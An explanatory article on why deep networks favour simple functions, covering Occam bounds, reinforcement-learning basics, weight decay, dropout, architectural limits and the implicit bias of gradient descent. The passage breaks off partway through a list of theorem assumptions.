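# Why deep networks tend to learn simple functions, and how far this holds in reinforcement learning

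## What a simple function is, and how learning from labels differs from learning from rewards

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, organized in layers. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest and takes a short step in that direction, usually using a small random batch of examples each time. In supervised learning, each example comes with a label that gives the desired output, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. In reinforcement learning, the network picks actions and receives a reward that measures how well things went, but it isn't given the right actions.

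Most modern networks are overparameterized, meaning that they have more weights than they need to fit their training data. Many different settings of the weights, called interpolating solutions, then give zero training error. They can produce very different outputs for inputs outside the training set. Trained networks nevertheless tend to do well on new inputs, so something must make training favor solutions that generalize. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favor some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Some of it may come from explicit regularization, a deliberate change to training that discourages certain solutions. Implicit bias is the part that comes from the training algorithm itself, with no penalty added to the loss.

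A popular proposal is that networks have a simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list such a bias among the answers current theory offers, but add that theorists have not yet shown how it arises in real networks.

### One equation, two unknowns

The smallest example of the problem needs two weights and one training example. Let the model multiply its two inputs by w1 and w2 and add the results. The training input is (1, 2) and the target is 5, so a perfect fit requires

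w1 + 2·w2 = 5.

The weights (5, 0), (1, 2), (0, 2.5) and (−5, 5) all satisfy this, as does every other point on the straight line through them. For a new input, (2, 1), these four solutions predict 10, 4, 2.5 and −5. The training data gives no reason to prefer one prediction over another, and collecting the same example a thousand times would not help.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on functions that take seven yes/no inputs and return a yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations. A training set of 64 doesn't determine the answers for the other 64, so 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) fit it perfectly. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than flipping a coin on the unseen half.

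### Networks that memorize noise

For a long time, the standard explanation of why learning works relied on limits to the hypothesis class, the set of all functions a model can represent. If the class is limited enough, a function from it that fits many examples probably doesn't fit them by luck. One measure of how limited the class is is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every possible pattern of labels.

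*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this explanation could apply to working image classifiers. The researchers replaced all the labels in CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with random ones and trained networks without retuning anything. A network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but only 9.78% on test images, which is about chance. With the true labels and no explicit regularization, the same network again reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on test images. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Other networks fitted images of pure noise.

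The same experiments also tested explicit regularization. Weight decay (a pull on all weights towards zero) and random cropping of the images together raised the CIFAR10 test score from 85.75% to 89.05%, a modest gain on a network that already generalized. The gain on ImageNet was larger, from 59.8% to 77.84%, though training on altered copies of the images accounted for 13 of those 18 points by itself. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels when trained with both weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training). Explicit regularization therefore helps, but it doesn't explain most of the networks' success on test data or prevent memorization.

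This made inductive bias the central question because the network design and training algorithm were the same in both runs, yet one run generalized and the other memorized. An explanation based only on the size of the hypothesis class must predict the same outcome for both, so it is wrong about one. The 2026 essay *the paper that killed deep learning theory* extends the point to any property of the learning algorithm that does not depend on the data. Solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly exist, and one can produce them on purpose by adding the test images to the training set with random labels. An explanation must therefore show why ordinary training on real labels favors other solutions. It cannot assume that memorization is impossible, because the built-in assumptions of deep networks are too loose to rule it out, as *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017)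 observed in an early response.

### Measures of simplicity

"Simple" means very little until someone says how to measure it. These are the measures that matter most in this field:

- Description length is the length of the shortest program that prints the function's answers, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute it in general, so experimenters use a stand-in, often Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by pointing back to stretches that have already occurred.
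- Weight norm is the overall size of the weights, most often the square root of the sum of their squares. It belongs to the weights more than to the function, since two networks with different norms can compute exactly the same thing.
- Rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix. A 100-by-100 matrix of rank one takes 199 numbers to specify instead of 10,000, and the effective rank of a network's last hidden layer goes by the name of feature rank.
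- Frequency and sensitivity both concern how quickly the output changes as the input changes. A low-frequency function varies slowly, and a low-sensitivity function mostly keeps its answer when someone alters the input a little.
- The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how fast the volume of near-optimal weights around a solution shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss tightens. Slow shrinkage gives a low LLC and counts as simple; the coefficient also enters a formula, the free energy, that predicts which solutions Bayesian learning favours.

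These measures can disagree about which function is simpler. Consider two functions that label each whole number from 0 to 999 with a 0 or 1. The first labels even numbers 0 and odd numbers 1. The second gives 0 up to 136, 1 from 137 to 401, 0 from 402 to 810, and 1 after that. The first has the shorter description ("repeat 01 five hundred times"), since the second needs three arbitrary numbers. But the first changes its answer 999 times and the second only three times. The odd-even function is therefore simpler by description length, but by frequency or sensitivity it is about as complex as a function on these numbers can be.

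Trained networks show the same sort of conflict. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a network's output bends along straight lines between data points. They fitted polynomials to the output and averaged their degrees, weighted by the coefficients, to get an "effective degree". Across 27 training settings for one image classifier, effective degree correlated at 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy, so networks whose outputs bent less tended to generalize better. Weight norm correlated negatively with the gap. The 0.94 is somewhat inflated because they reported the best variant of each measure, but that does not affect the sign.

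An older example comes from the random-label paper, in which the smallest-norm solution that exactly fitted a set of handwritten digit images had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a standard preprocessing step, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. The two norms belong to different versions of the inputs, so this is not quite a like-for-like comparison, but it is enough to show that a smaller norm doesn't always mean a better function.

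### When a preference for simplicity helps

Suppose a learner has seen the yes/no labels of all inputs except two. The missing labels could turn out four ways, and whatever the learner guesses, it gets one of the two right on average over the four. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this result. Averaged over all possible target functions, every learner is right on exactly half of the unseen yes/no cases, whether it prefers simple functions or complicated ones.

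The no free lunch theorem averages over all possible targets, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that almost all of these are patternless. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets are far more compressible. The same researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables from unrelated fields, and in most cases the compressed labels took up far less space than a plain listing, even counting the bits needed to store the network.

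So a preference for simplicity helps when, and only when, the targets are simple by the same measure. In the seven-input experiments of Mingard and colleagues, whose randomly drawn networks already favour simple functions, a strong simplicity bias gave much lower test error on simple targets and almost no advantage on very complex ones. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) ask why the data that people care about are so simple, which is a question about the world that no study of networks can settle.

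### The dispute over Occam bounds

There is a family of theorems that seems to get around all this and prove that simple functions are the safer bet whatever the target. The usual version goes as follows. Before seeing any data, give each candidate function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every candidate satisfies

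true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

Suppose P(h) halves with each extra bit in the description of h. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a function with a 1,000-bit description then has a true error at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. For a 10,000-bit description, the margin is about 26 points. Functions with shorter descriptions get a better guarantee, which looks like a proof of Occam's razor.

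The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), accepts the theorem but rejects the moral. The proof works because there are few short descriptions, and any other small set would do as well. As an example, Shalizi numbers all possible rules and allows only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples there are 168 such rules, and the chance that any with a true error of 2% or more fits all the data is below one in three million. Yet nearly all of these rules have gigantic serial numbers and are enormous programs when written out in the ordinary way. (Each could be described briefly by giving m, but an arbitrary list of 168 long programs, drawn up before seeing the data, would serve equally well.) The philosopher Daniel Herrmann went further in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that searches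 only the most complex hypotheses and is supposed to learn just as fast.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that a small set is useful only if it contains the target or something close to it. Restricting the search to a strange list of long programs therefore requires knowing in advance that the answer is on the list. A search that starts with the shortest descriptions and gradually allows longer ones will eventually reach the target without any prior knowledge of it, and its early stages stay small because the number of functions grows exponentially with description length. They add that a "most complex" hypothesis often does not exist, since one can always write a longer description of the same function. Still, they concede the critics' main point that this makes simplicity a practical way to organize a search, not a sign of truth.

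*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) partly defends a preference for simplicity. It argues that the simplicity that matters in these theorems belongs to classes of functions rather than single functions. A class of a few very complicated functions is simple, while the class of sine curves sin(αx), which have only one adjustable number, has infinite VC dimension and so counts as complex. To get an error guarantee from a very rich class, one has to divide it into limited subclasses and penalize the use of richer ones, even if the truth is complicated. But the theory does not determine which division to choose.

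The critics seem right about what the theorem proves, and the replies explain why the razor is useful anyway. For neural networks, a bound of this kind is informative only if training finds functions that had a large weight beforehand. Whether it does is an empirical question about networks.

### Learning from rewards

An agent starts in the bottom-left square of a three-by-three grid and on each turn moves up, down, left or right. A coin lies in the top-right square. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives a reward.

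The agent's policy is the function that turns what it observes (here, which square it is on) into probabilities of the four moves. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with a discount for delay. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, a shortest route of four moves has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. A value function estimates the expected return from a given square, or from a move on that square. For an agent that always takes a shortest route, the correct values are 1 next to the coin, then 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 going back to the start.

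An agent can learn by estimating these values and then choosing the moves that lead to high ones. Suppose all the estimates begin at zero. The first time the agent steps onto the coin, the estimate for the square it came from moves towards 1. The next time it enters that square from one further back, the target for the further square is 0.9 times the *current estimate* for the nearer one. Training a value function towards a target that includes the learner's own estimate for the next step is called bootstrapping, and temporal difference (TD) learning is the family of methods that do this. Unlike the fixed labels in supervised learning, a bootstrapped target changes whenever the weights change, and errors in the estimates make the target wrong too.

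The other main way is policy gradient, which skips the detour and adjusts the policy's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. In its basic form the agent plays an episode, and the algorithm then makes each move it chose more probable, in proportion to the return that followed:

average of [ return × gradient of log(probability of the chosen move) ].

An episode that reaches the coin in four moves has a return of 0.729. One that takes ten moves has a return of 0.387, so training reinforces its moves roughly half as strongly, and over many episodes the agent comes to favor short routes. Basic policy gradient is on-policy, meaning it learns only from actions sampled from the current policy. Off-policy methods can also use other data, such as stored episodes from older versions of the agent or recordings of a human player. The same terms apply to language models, where the policy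 is the model, the observation is the text so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and the reward may be a score for the finished answer.

The policy is underdetermined here too, because six different routes reach the coin in four moves and all of them earn 0.729. An agent that settles on "right, right, up, up" never visits the top-left square again, so no further reward bears directly on what it would do there. Unlike in supervised learning, where someone else chose the training set, the examples the agent gets depend on its own policy, and therefore on its weights.

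An agent's policy, value function and goal can also differ in how simple they are. In a corridor with its only exit at the right-hand end, a large reward for leaving and a different small penalty on every square, the best policy is "go right" everywhere, but the value function has to reflect all the penalties. The reverse is true in an endless row of rooms with four buttons each, where one button per room gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent on, and the correct button varies from room to room with no pattern. Every room has the same value, 10 at a discount of 0.9, but the policy has to specify the correct button for each room. A goal, in the sense of what the agent's behaviour is competently aimed at, can be simple even when the policy and value function are not. "Reach the exit" is a short goal even in a maze where both the best policy and the value function are complicated. In the grid,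 "get the coin" and "get to the top-right corner" are both short goals that require the same moves in every training episode, and they differ only once somebody moves the coin.

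## Theorems on weight decay, dropout and architecture

Weight decay, dropout and network architecture are the easiest sources of inductive bias to analyze, because in simple cases we can derive exactly which solutions each one favors. We begin with the two-weight model from the previous section, which has one training example (input (1, 2), target 5) and a line of weight settings that fit it perfectly.

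### Weight decay as a penalty

Weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, multiplied by a strength λ. With squared error, training then minimizes

(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)² + λ·(w1² + w2²).

Setting the derivatives to zero gives w1 = 5/(5 + λ) and w2 = 10/(5 + λ). At λ = 1 the solution is the single point (0.83, 1.67) instead of a line. The fit is no longer perfect, since the model predicts 4.17 for the training input. As λ goes to zero, the weights approach (1, 2), the point on the original line closest to the origin. The second weight is always twice the first because the second input is twice as large, so changing the second weight has twice the effect on the output.

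Weight decay is named for its effect on each gradient step. The slope of the penalty at each weight is proportional to that weight, so every step multiplies the weights by a number slightly below one, in addition to applying the correction from the data.

The penalty also has a statistical reading. Suppose that each weight came from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution around zero with variance τ², and that each target is the model's output plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights given the data are those that minimize

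error²/(2σ²) + (w1² + w2²)/(2τ²),

which is the same problem with λ = σ²/τ². Strength 1 amounts to assuming that the weights vary as much as the noise does. But this is an assumption about weights, and it takes more work to find out which functions it favors.

### From small weights to simple functions

In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) did that work for networks with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of as many ReLU units as needed. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

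A unit with incoming weight a, bias b and outgoing weight c adds c·max(0, a·x + b) to the output. Its graph is flat on one side of a kink and has slope a·c on the other, so the slope changes by |a·c| at the kink. Many pairs of weights give the same change. For a change of 4, the pair (4, 1) has a sum of squares of 17, while (2, 2) has only 8. Weight decay favors the equal split, where half the sum of squares is exactly |a·c|. Adding up the units gives the theorem, in which the smallest possible value of half the squared norm for a function f is

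max( total change of slope of f, |slope at the far left + slope at the far right| ).

The second quantity matters for functions such as straight lines, which never change slope but still need nonzero weights.

In this network, weight decay favors low-frequency functions rather than functions with short descriptions, as the two labelings of the numbers 0 to 999 in the previous section show. To reproduce the odd-even labels exactly, the network has to zigzag, with 998 turns that each change the slope by 2, for a total penalty of 1,996. The penalty for the function with three arbitrary thresholds is only 6.

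Joining the data points with straight lines always achieves the minimum penalty, but other functions usually do too. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units to fit the same ten points, and both reached the minimum with visibly different curves. A gradual change in slope is penalized no more than an abrupt change of the same total size. The theorem also leaves biases out of the penalty, so the penalty for a kink doesn't depend on its location. Penalizing biases would substantially change the result. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) extends the analysis to several inputs, where the penalty involves higher derivatives of the function integrated over planes.

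Depth changes what the penalty favors. Consider a network without ReLUs, whose L layers multiply together into one matrix. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its independent directions, and its rank is the number of them that aren't zero. The cheapest way for L layers to stretch a direction by s is for each to stretch it by the L-th root of s, which costs L·s^(2/L) in squared weights. Here is the cost of two matrices, one stretching a single direction by 10 and the other stretching two directions by 5 each:

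| Layers | One direction by 10 (rank one) | Two directions by 5 (rank two) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 17.9 |

With a single layer, the weight decay penalty is smaller when the stretching is spread across many directions, while with four layers it is smaller when the stretching is concentrated in a few. With two layers, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values (the nuclear norm). This can still lower the rank during training, because the penalty pushes a singular value down just as strongly when the value is close to zero. The calculation is no longer exact when there are ReLUs between the layers.

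Attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, contains a real example of the two-layer case. It multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix with no ReLU between them, so weight decay should lower the rank of the product. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, using models with about a billion weights. The rank fell steadily as they raised the weight decay, and a setting of 1.0 roughly halved it. At 0.1, the usual default, the matrices were close to full rank. A second pair of matrices in the same attention layers, to which the same argument applies, stayed nearly full rank even at 1.0. The effect is in the direction the theorem predicts, but at ordinary settings it is too weak to explain much.

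### Dropout penalizes contributions

In *Dropout* (2014), Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues presented randomly switching off units as a way to stop units from relying too heavily on particular others. Dropout also amounts to a penalty when it is applied to the inputs of a linear model.

Keep each input with probability p, and divide the ones that remain by p so that the average prediction stays the same. Input j then contributes xj·wj/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. The mean of this contribution is xj·wj, and its variance is ((1−p)/p)·xj²·wj². An average squared error always equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction, and the inputs drop out independently, so their variances add. Dropout therefore minimizes, on average,

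(y − Σ xj·wj)² + ((1−p)/p)·Σ xj²·wj².

Srivastava and colleagues derived the same result for a full dataset. The difference from weight decay is the factor xj², which makes the penalty depend on how much an input *contributes* and not on the size of its weight. At p = 0.5 the factor (1−p)/p is 1, and the running example becomes

(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)² + w1² + 4·w2².

The contributions w1 and 2·w2 now enter the formula in the same way, so they are equal at the minimum. The solution is (1.67, 0.83), which is the weight-decay solution with its numbers swapped.

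| | Weights | Contributions of the two inputs | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, λ = 1 | 0.83, 1.67 | 0.83, 3.33 | 4.17 | 3.33 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 1.67, 0.83 | 1.67, 1.67 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

When two inputs differ in size, weight decay draws most of the prediction from the larger one, whereas dropout draws equally on both, so losing either does the same damage. The dropout penalty also doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Recording a length in centimeters instead of meters makes its weight a hundred times smaller but leaves its contribution to the prediction and the penalty unchanged. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) notes that when all inputs have the same scale, dropout in linear regression becomes ordinary weight decay (also called ridge regression).

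That equivalence does not hold for classifiers. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, approximated dropout's penalty for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs the probability q of a "yes". Each example adds an amount proportional to q(1−q)·xj²·wj² for each input xj with weight wj. An input that is usually zero, such as a rare word in a document, adds nothing to the penalty on examples where it is absent. Where it is present, it adds little if q is close to 0 or 1, since q(1−q) is then small. Dropout therefore allows large weights on rare but informative inputs. In a simulation with 50 such inputs among 1,000 uninformative ones, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test cases containing a useful signal, against 66% for weight decay. Over all test cases, the gap was only two percentage points.

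Helmbold and Long (2014) proved in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* that in linear classification the dropout penalty can fall as a weight grows, and that for some data it stays bounded however large the weights become. They also constructed some data sources that suit dropout better than weight decay, and others that suit weight decay better.

### What is known about dropout in deep networks

No simple exact formula covers deep networks in general, but some special cases have one. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), also in a paper called *Dropout*, treated a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, dropping the hidden units. With keep probability p, the penalty is

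((1−p)/p)·Σ (squared outgoing weights of unit j)·(average squared activity of unit j).

The dropout penalty has the same form as in the linear formula, with hidden units in place of inputs. For deep networks without ReLUs, *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Mianjy and Arora, 2019) showed that the closest convex function lying below the dropout penalty is proportional to the square of the nuclear norm, so dropout also favours low rank. Unlike the weight decay penalty, the dropout penalty does not change if one layer's weights are doubled and the next layer's are halved. The low-rank interpretation depends on the data, however. Arora and colleagues argue that if the inputs don't vary equally in all directions, the penalty for these networks amounts to rescaling the parameters and does not meaningfully control capacity.

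The effect of dropout also depends on width. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) analyzes training as the hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, and finds that the penalty remains in only two of the possible limits. In one, the keep probability shrinks as the layer widens, so that the average number of active units stays fixed. At an ordinary fixed dropout rate, the random omissions average out across the many units.

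Dropout also regularizes through the noise it adds to the updates, an effect that no penalty captures. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) separated this effect from the penalty by averaging the loss over several random dropout patterns at each step. This makes the updates less noisy but leaves the average objective, including the penalty, unchanged. In recurrent language models, performance on new text got sharply worse as the number of patterns grew, which should not happen if dropout worked only as a penalty. Adding suitable artificial noise restored the performance. Even with 32 patterns, the network overfitted less than one without dropout, so the penalty and the noise both help. By the definitions used here, dropout is partly explicit regularization and partly a source of implicit bias.

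Wei and colleagues then derived approximate formulas for both parts and used them to replace dropout in recurrent networks and transformers, with about the same results. Their penalty measures how strongly the loss on the training examples changes when the hidden layers are slightly disturbed. Of the measures in the previous section, this is closest to sensitivity, which involves disturbing the input instead.

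### Hard limits and soft preferences in the architecture

Weight decay and dropout favor some functions over others, but enough data can outweigh that preference. An architecture can also rule out some functions regardless of the data.

The convolution, the standard building block of image networks, restricts a layer in two ways. Each output depends only on a small patch of the input, and all positions share the same weights. For example, a linear layer that gives each pixel in a ring of four a new value has 16 weights if each output can depend on all four pixels. If every weight is −1, 0 or 1, the layer can compute 3¹⁶ functions, about 43 million. If each output depends only on its own pixel and the two neighbors, the layer has 12 weights and can compute 531,441 functions. Sharing one set of three weights across all positions reduces this to 27. For a 32-by-32 image and 3-by-3 patches, with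 the edges wrapped around, the same two restrictions reduce the number of weights from 1,048,576 to 9,216 and then to 9.

The functions that remain treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears, so shifting the input shifts the output. They have short descriptions (nine numbers instead of a million), but they aren't necessarily low-frequency. For example, a filter with weights −1, 2, −1 responds most strongly to pixels that alternate between light and dark. Hard limits of this sort don't prevent memorization either, because a deep stack of convolutions with many filters per layer is much less restricted than a single one. The classifiers that fitted random image labels in the previous section were convolutional.

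Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, have hard limits too. When they generate text, a mask stops each position from using anything that comes later. Their preference for functions of low sensitivity is softer, and it comes from the way attention works. At each position, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from the n positions it can see. It gives position i a score si and the weight

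exp(si) / (exp(s1) + … + exp(sn)).

If all attention scores lie between −B and B, no position in a text of n words can receive more than exp(2B)/n of the total attention. With B = 1 and n = 1,000, this limit is 0.74%, so altering one distant word barely changes the weighted average. The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd number of ones. Changing any bit reverses the parity, so parity is as sensitive as a function can be. Computing it on long strings requires either later layers that greatly magnify tiny differences or scores that grow with the length.

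Michael Hahn published a bound of this kind in 2020. In 2024 Hahn and Mark Rofin proved a stronger result that also covers normalization layers, which can contribute to the magnification. They showed that transformers that compute highly sensitive functions on long inputs occupy isolated points in weight space, where small changes to the weights destroy the function. Such solutions exist at any fixed length, but training is unlikely to find them or stay there.

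The argument applies when the answer depends on much of the input at once. An attention head can still concentrate on a few positions, because the score it needs grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This may be why attention sometimes has a theoretical advantage on parities that involve only some of the bits. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites a theorem by Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) in which a single attention head finds the relevant bits efficiently and a comparable network without attention does not. The paper also describes work by Teney and colleagues, who trace simplicity bias to components such as the nonlinearity, normalization and the shortcuts between layers. By changing the nonlinearity, they built networks with a bias towards *complex* functions. So whether a neural network has a simplicity bias depends on its design.

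### Normalization turns weight decay into a step-size control

Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them to a standard size. If one of these directly follows a layer with weights w, multiplying w by any positive constant doesn't change the normalized output, because the normalization divides the constant out. The squared-norm penalty on w can therefore be made arbitrarily small without changing the function, so it doesn't favor any function over another. The results about slope and rank do not carry over to these weights.

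Weight decay still affects training by changing how far each step goes. Since the loss is the same at w and at c·w, the gradient at c·w is c times smaller. The weights there are c times larger, so a step of plain gradient descent changes them by a fraction that is c² times smaller. Doubling the weights therefore has the same effect on this relative step as dividing the learning rate (the number that sets the step length) by four. The change in the function depends on the relative step, which people often call the effective learning rate.

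*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that low weight decay looks like the better setting early in the training of image classifiers, because the loss falls faster, but produces a worse final model. With low weight decay the weights grow, which shrinks the effective learning rate. The early improvement comes from these smaller steps, so it is little evidence of whether the network is finding a simpler function.

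Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each update so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. When noise dominates the updates, each step adds about η² to the average squared weight, and weight decay of strength λ removes a fraction 2ηλ of it. These effects balance when a typical weight has size √(η/2λ). For η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this size is 0.07, and each step changes a weight by about 1.4%. Without decay, the weights grow in a random walk, so the relative size of each step keeps shrinking. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) studies OLMo 2, a language model design that applies decay to everything except the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words). By training versions with different exemptions from decay, it traces the growth in norm and the resulting drop in effective learning rate to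 the embeddings.

### What weight decay does in language models

The clearest evidence on this mechanism comes from *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026). They applied weight decay to a model with 1.4 billion weights for the first 44% of training and then switched it off. At that point, the model's loss on new text was 0.26 worse than that of a model trained without decay, and its weights were about a seventh the size. It overtook the undecayed model after 73% of training and finished 0.0275 better. Its weights were still about a third smaller at the end, so its steps stayed larger relative to its weights long after the decay had stopped.

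To test whether step sizes produced the gain, the researchers trained a smaller model with every weight norm held fixed, and imposed the relative step sizes recorded in earlier runs with and without decay. The step sizes from the run with decay gave a final loss 0.022 to 0.023 lower than those from the run without it, compared with a difference of 0.017 in the original runs. Most of the improvement came from steps taken after the decay had ended. Because the norms were the same, a preference for small-norm solutions can't explain it. The replays used a modified optimizer and don't exclude other causes, but they show that step sizes alone can produce an improvement of about the right size. Timing also matters, since a window of decay that began 60% of the way through training made the final loss worse.

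Whether steady weight decay lowers the loss depends heavily on how much data the model sees and whether the data repeat. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that standard language models with a billion weights gained nothing from it in a single pass over 96 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and converged faster without it. With one billion tokens repeated 96 times, removing it badly damaged the same kind of model. Han and colleagues did find a benefit in single-pass training, but only in shorter runs. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied the opposite extreme, with 200 million tokens shown to the model many times. The first two rows below come from Han and colleagues and the others from Kim and colleagues:

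| Training data | Weights in the model | Weight decay with the lowest loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per weight, one pass | 0.5 to 4 billion | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 140 tokens per weight, one pass | 1 billion | 0.1 |
| 200 million tokens, 16 passes | 150 million | 0.8 |
| 200 million tokens, 16 passes | 300 million | 1.6 |
| 200 million tokens, 8 passes | 600 million and 1.4 billion | 3.2 |

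The learning rates differ between rows, so the values are only roughly comparable, but the best decay setting for the largest models on repeated data is about 30 times the usual default. At the default, Kim and colleagues found that their model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million. With tuned decay, every increase in size helped. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, report a similar gain on 100 million tokens of repeated text. Strong decay and retuned training settings together lowered the loss of their 257-million-weight model from 3.88 to 3.42. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports that models needed more decay as repetition increased, especially small models.

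These results fit the traditional view that weight decay limits memorization, which matters most when a large model sees the same text repeatedly. In the models of Han and colleagues, more decay also steadily narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and on new text. But a lower loss on new text doesn't show which measure of simplicity improved, if any did. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the best decay strength grows in proportion to the batch size, the amount of data in each training step. A prior belief about weights would not involve batch size, so this result is easier to understand if decay mainly controls the dynamics of training.

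Stronger weight decay can improve a model's performance after further training, even when it raises the loss beforehand. Han and colleagues trained billion-weight models on 140 tokens per weight, and a decay of 0.3 gave a slightly higher loss than 0.1 (2.621 against 2.609). After further training on reasoning tasks, the model with the higher decay did noticeably better. The researchers suggest that less overfitting and more orderly internal representations make a model easier to adapt, though they did not test those explanations separately.

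Dropout has largely disappeared from the first stage of language model training. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.4 billion weights with one pass over the data. The models without dropout had the lowest loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training also gave worse results than leaving it out. When the training text repeats, a related kind of noise helps. Xu and colleagues used strong weight decay and added a second training loss, computed on text with randomly hidden tokens. This addition lowered the loss at every size they tried, by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million weights and 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion.

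## Theorems on what gradient descent prefers without any penalty

In the two-weight example, weight decay with a strength close to zero leads to the weights (1, 2). Gradient descent reaches the same point without any penalty if both weights start at zero. This is the simplest theorem about implicit bias, and most of the others extend it to richer models or different training methods.

### Linear regression

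If the loss is ½(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)², its gradient is the error multiplied by the training input (1, 2), so every step adds some multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore stay on the line of points (c, 2c), where only (1, 2) fits the example. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step halves the error, and the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), approaching (1, 2).

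The general proof is just as short. With many examples, each update is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so the final weights w are such a sum too. Let w + v be any other perfect fit. Both give the same outputs on the training data, so v contributes zero on every training input, which means that v is at right angles to all of them and hence to w. By Pythagoras,

‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²,

so every other perfect fit has a larger norm than w.

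The proof requires a linear model, weights that start at zero, and a learning rate small enough for training to converge. From any other start, gradient descent reaches the solution closest to where it began. For example, if it starts at (2, −1), it ends at (3, 1) and predicts 7 for the new input (2, 1) instead of 4. Gradient descent never changes the part of the starting weights that is at right angles to the training inputs, though weight decay would have removed it.

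How useful a small norm is also depends on how the inputs are represented. Halving the scale of the second input leads gradient descent to a different function, which predicts 6.25 for the same new case. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on the CIFAR10 images. Minimum-norm fits had a test error of 46% when they used the pixels with a standard similarity measure, and 17% when they used the outputs of a convolutional network with random filters. The theorem also doesn't extend to all learning from rewards. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* that policy gradient on a linear controller does not minimize this norm.

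### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on a loss that never reaches zero. Suppose a linear classifier answers "yes" when w1·x1 + w2·x2 is positive, and define the score of an example as this sum, with its sign flipped if the right answer is "no". A typical loss is e^(−score), added up over the examples. Once every score is positive, doubling the weights lowers the loss, so the weights grow forever. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the direction they grow in is then what matters, since it alone determines the answers.

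Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges to the one with the maximum margin, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. The theorem assumes that

- some linear classifier gets every training example right,
- the loss is smooth and falls towards zero exponentially as the score rises,
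- the learning rate is fixed and small enough.

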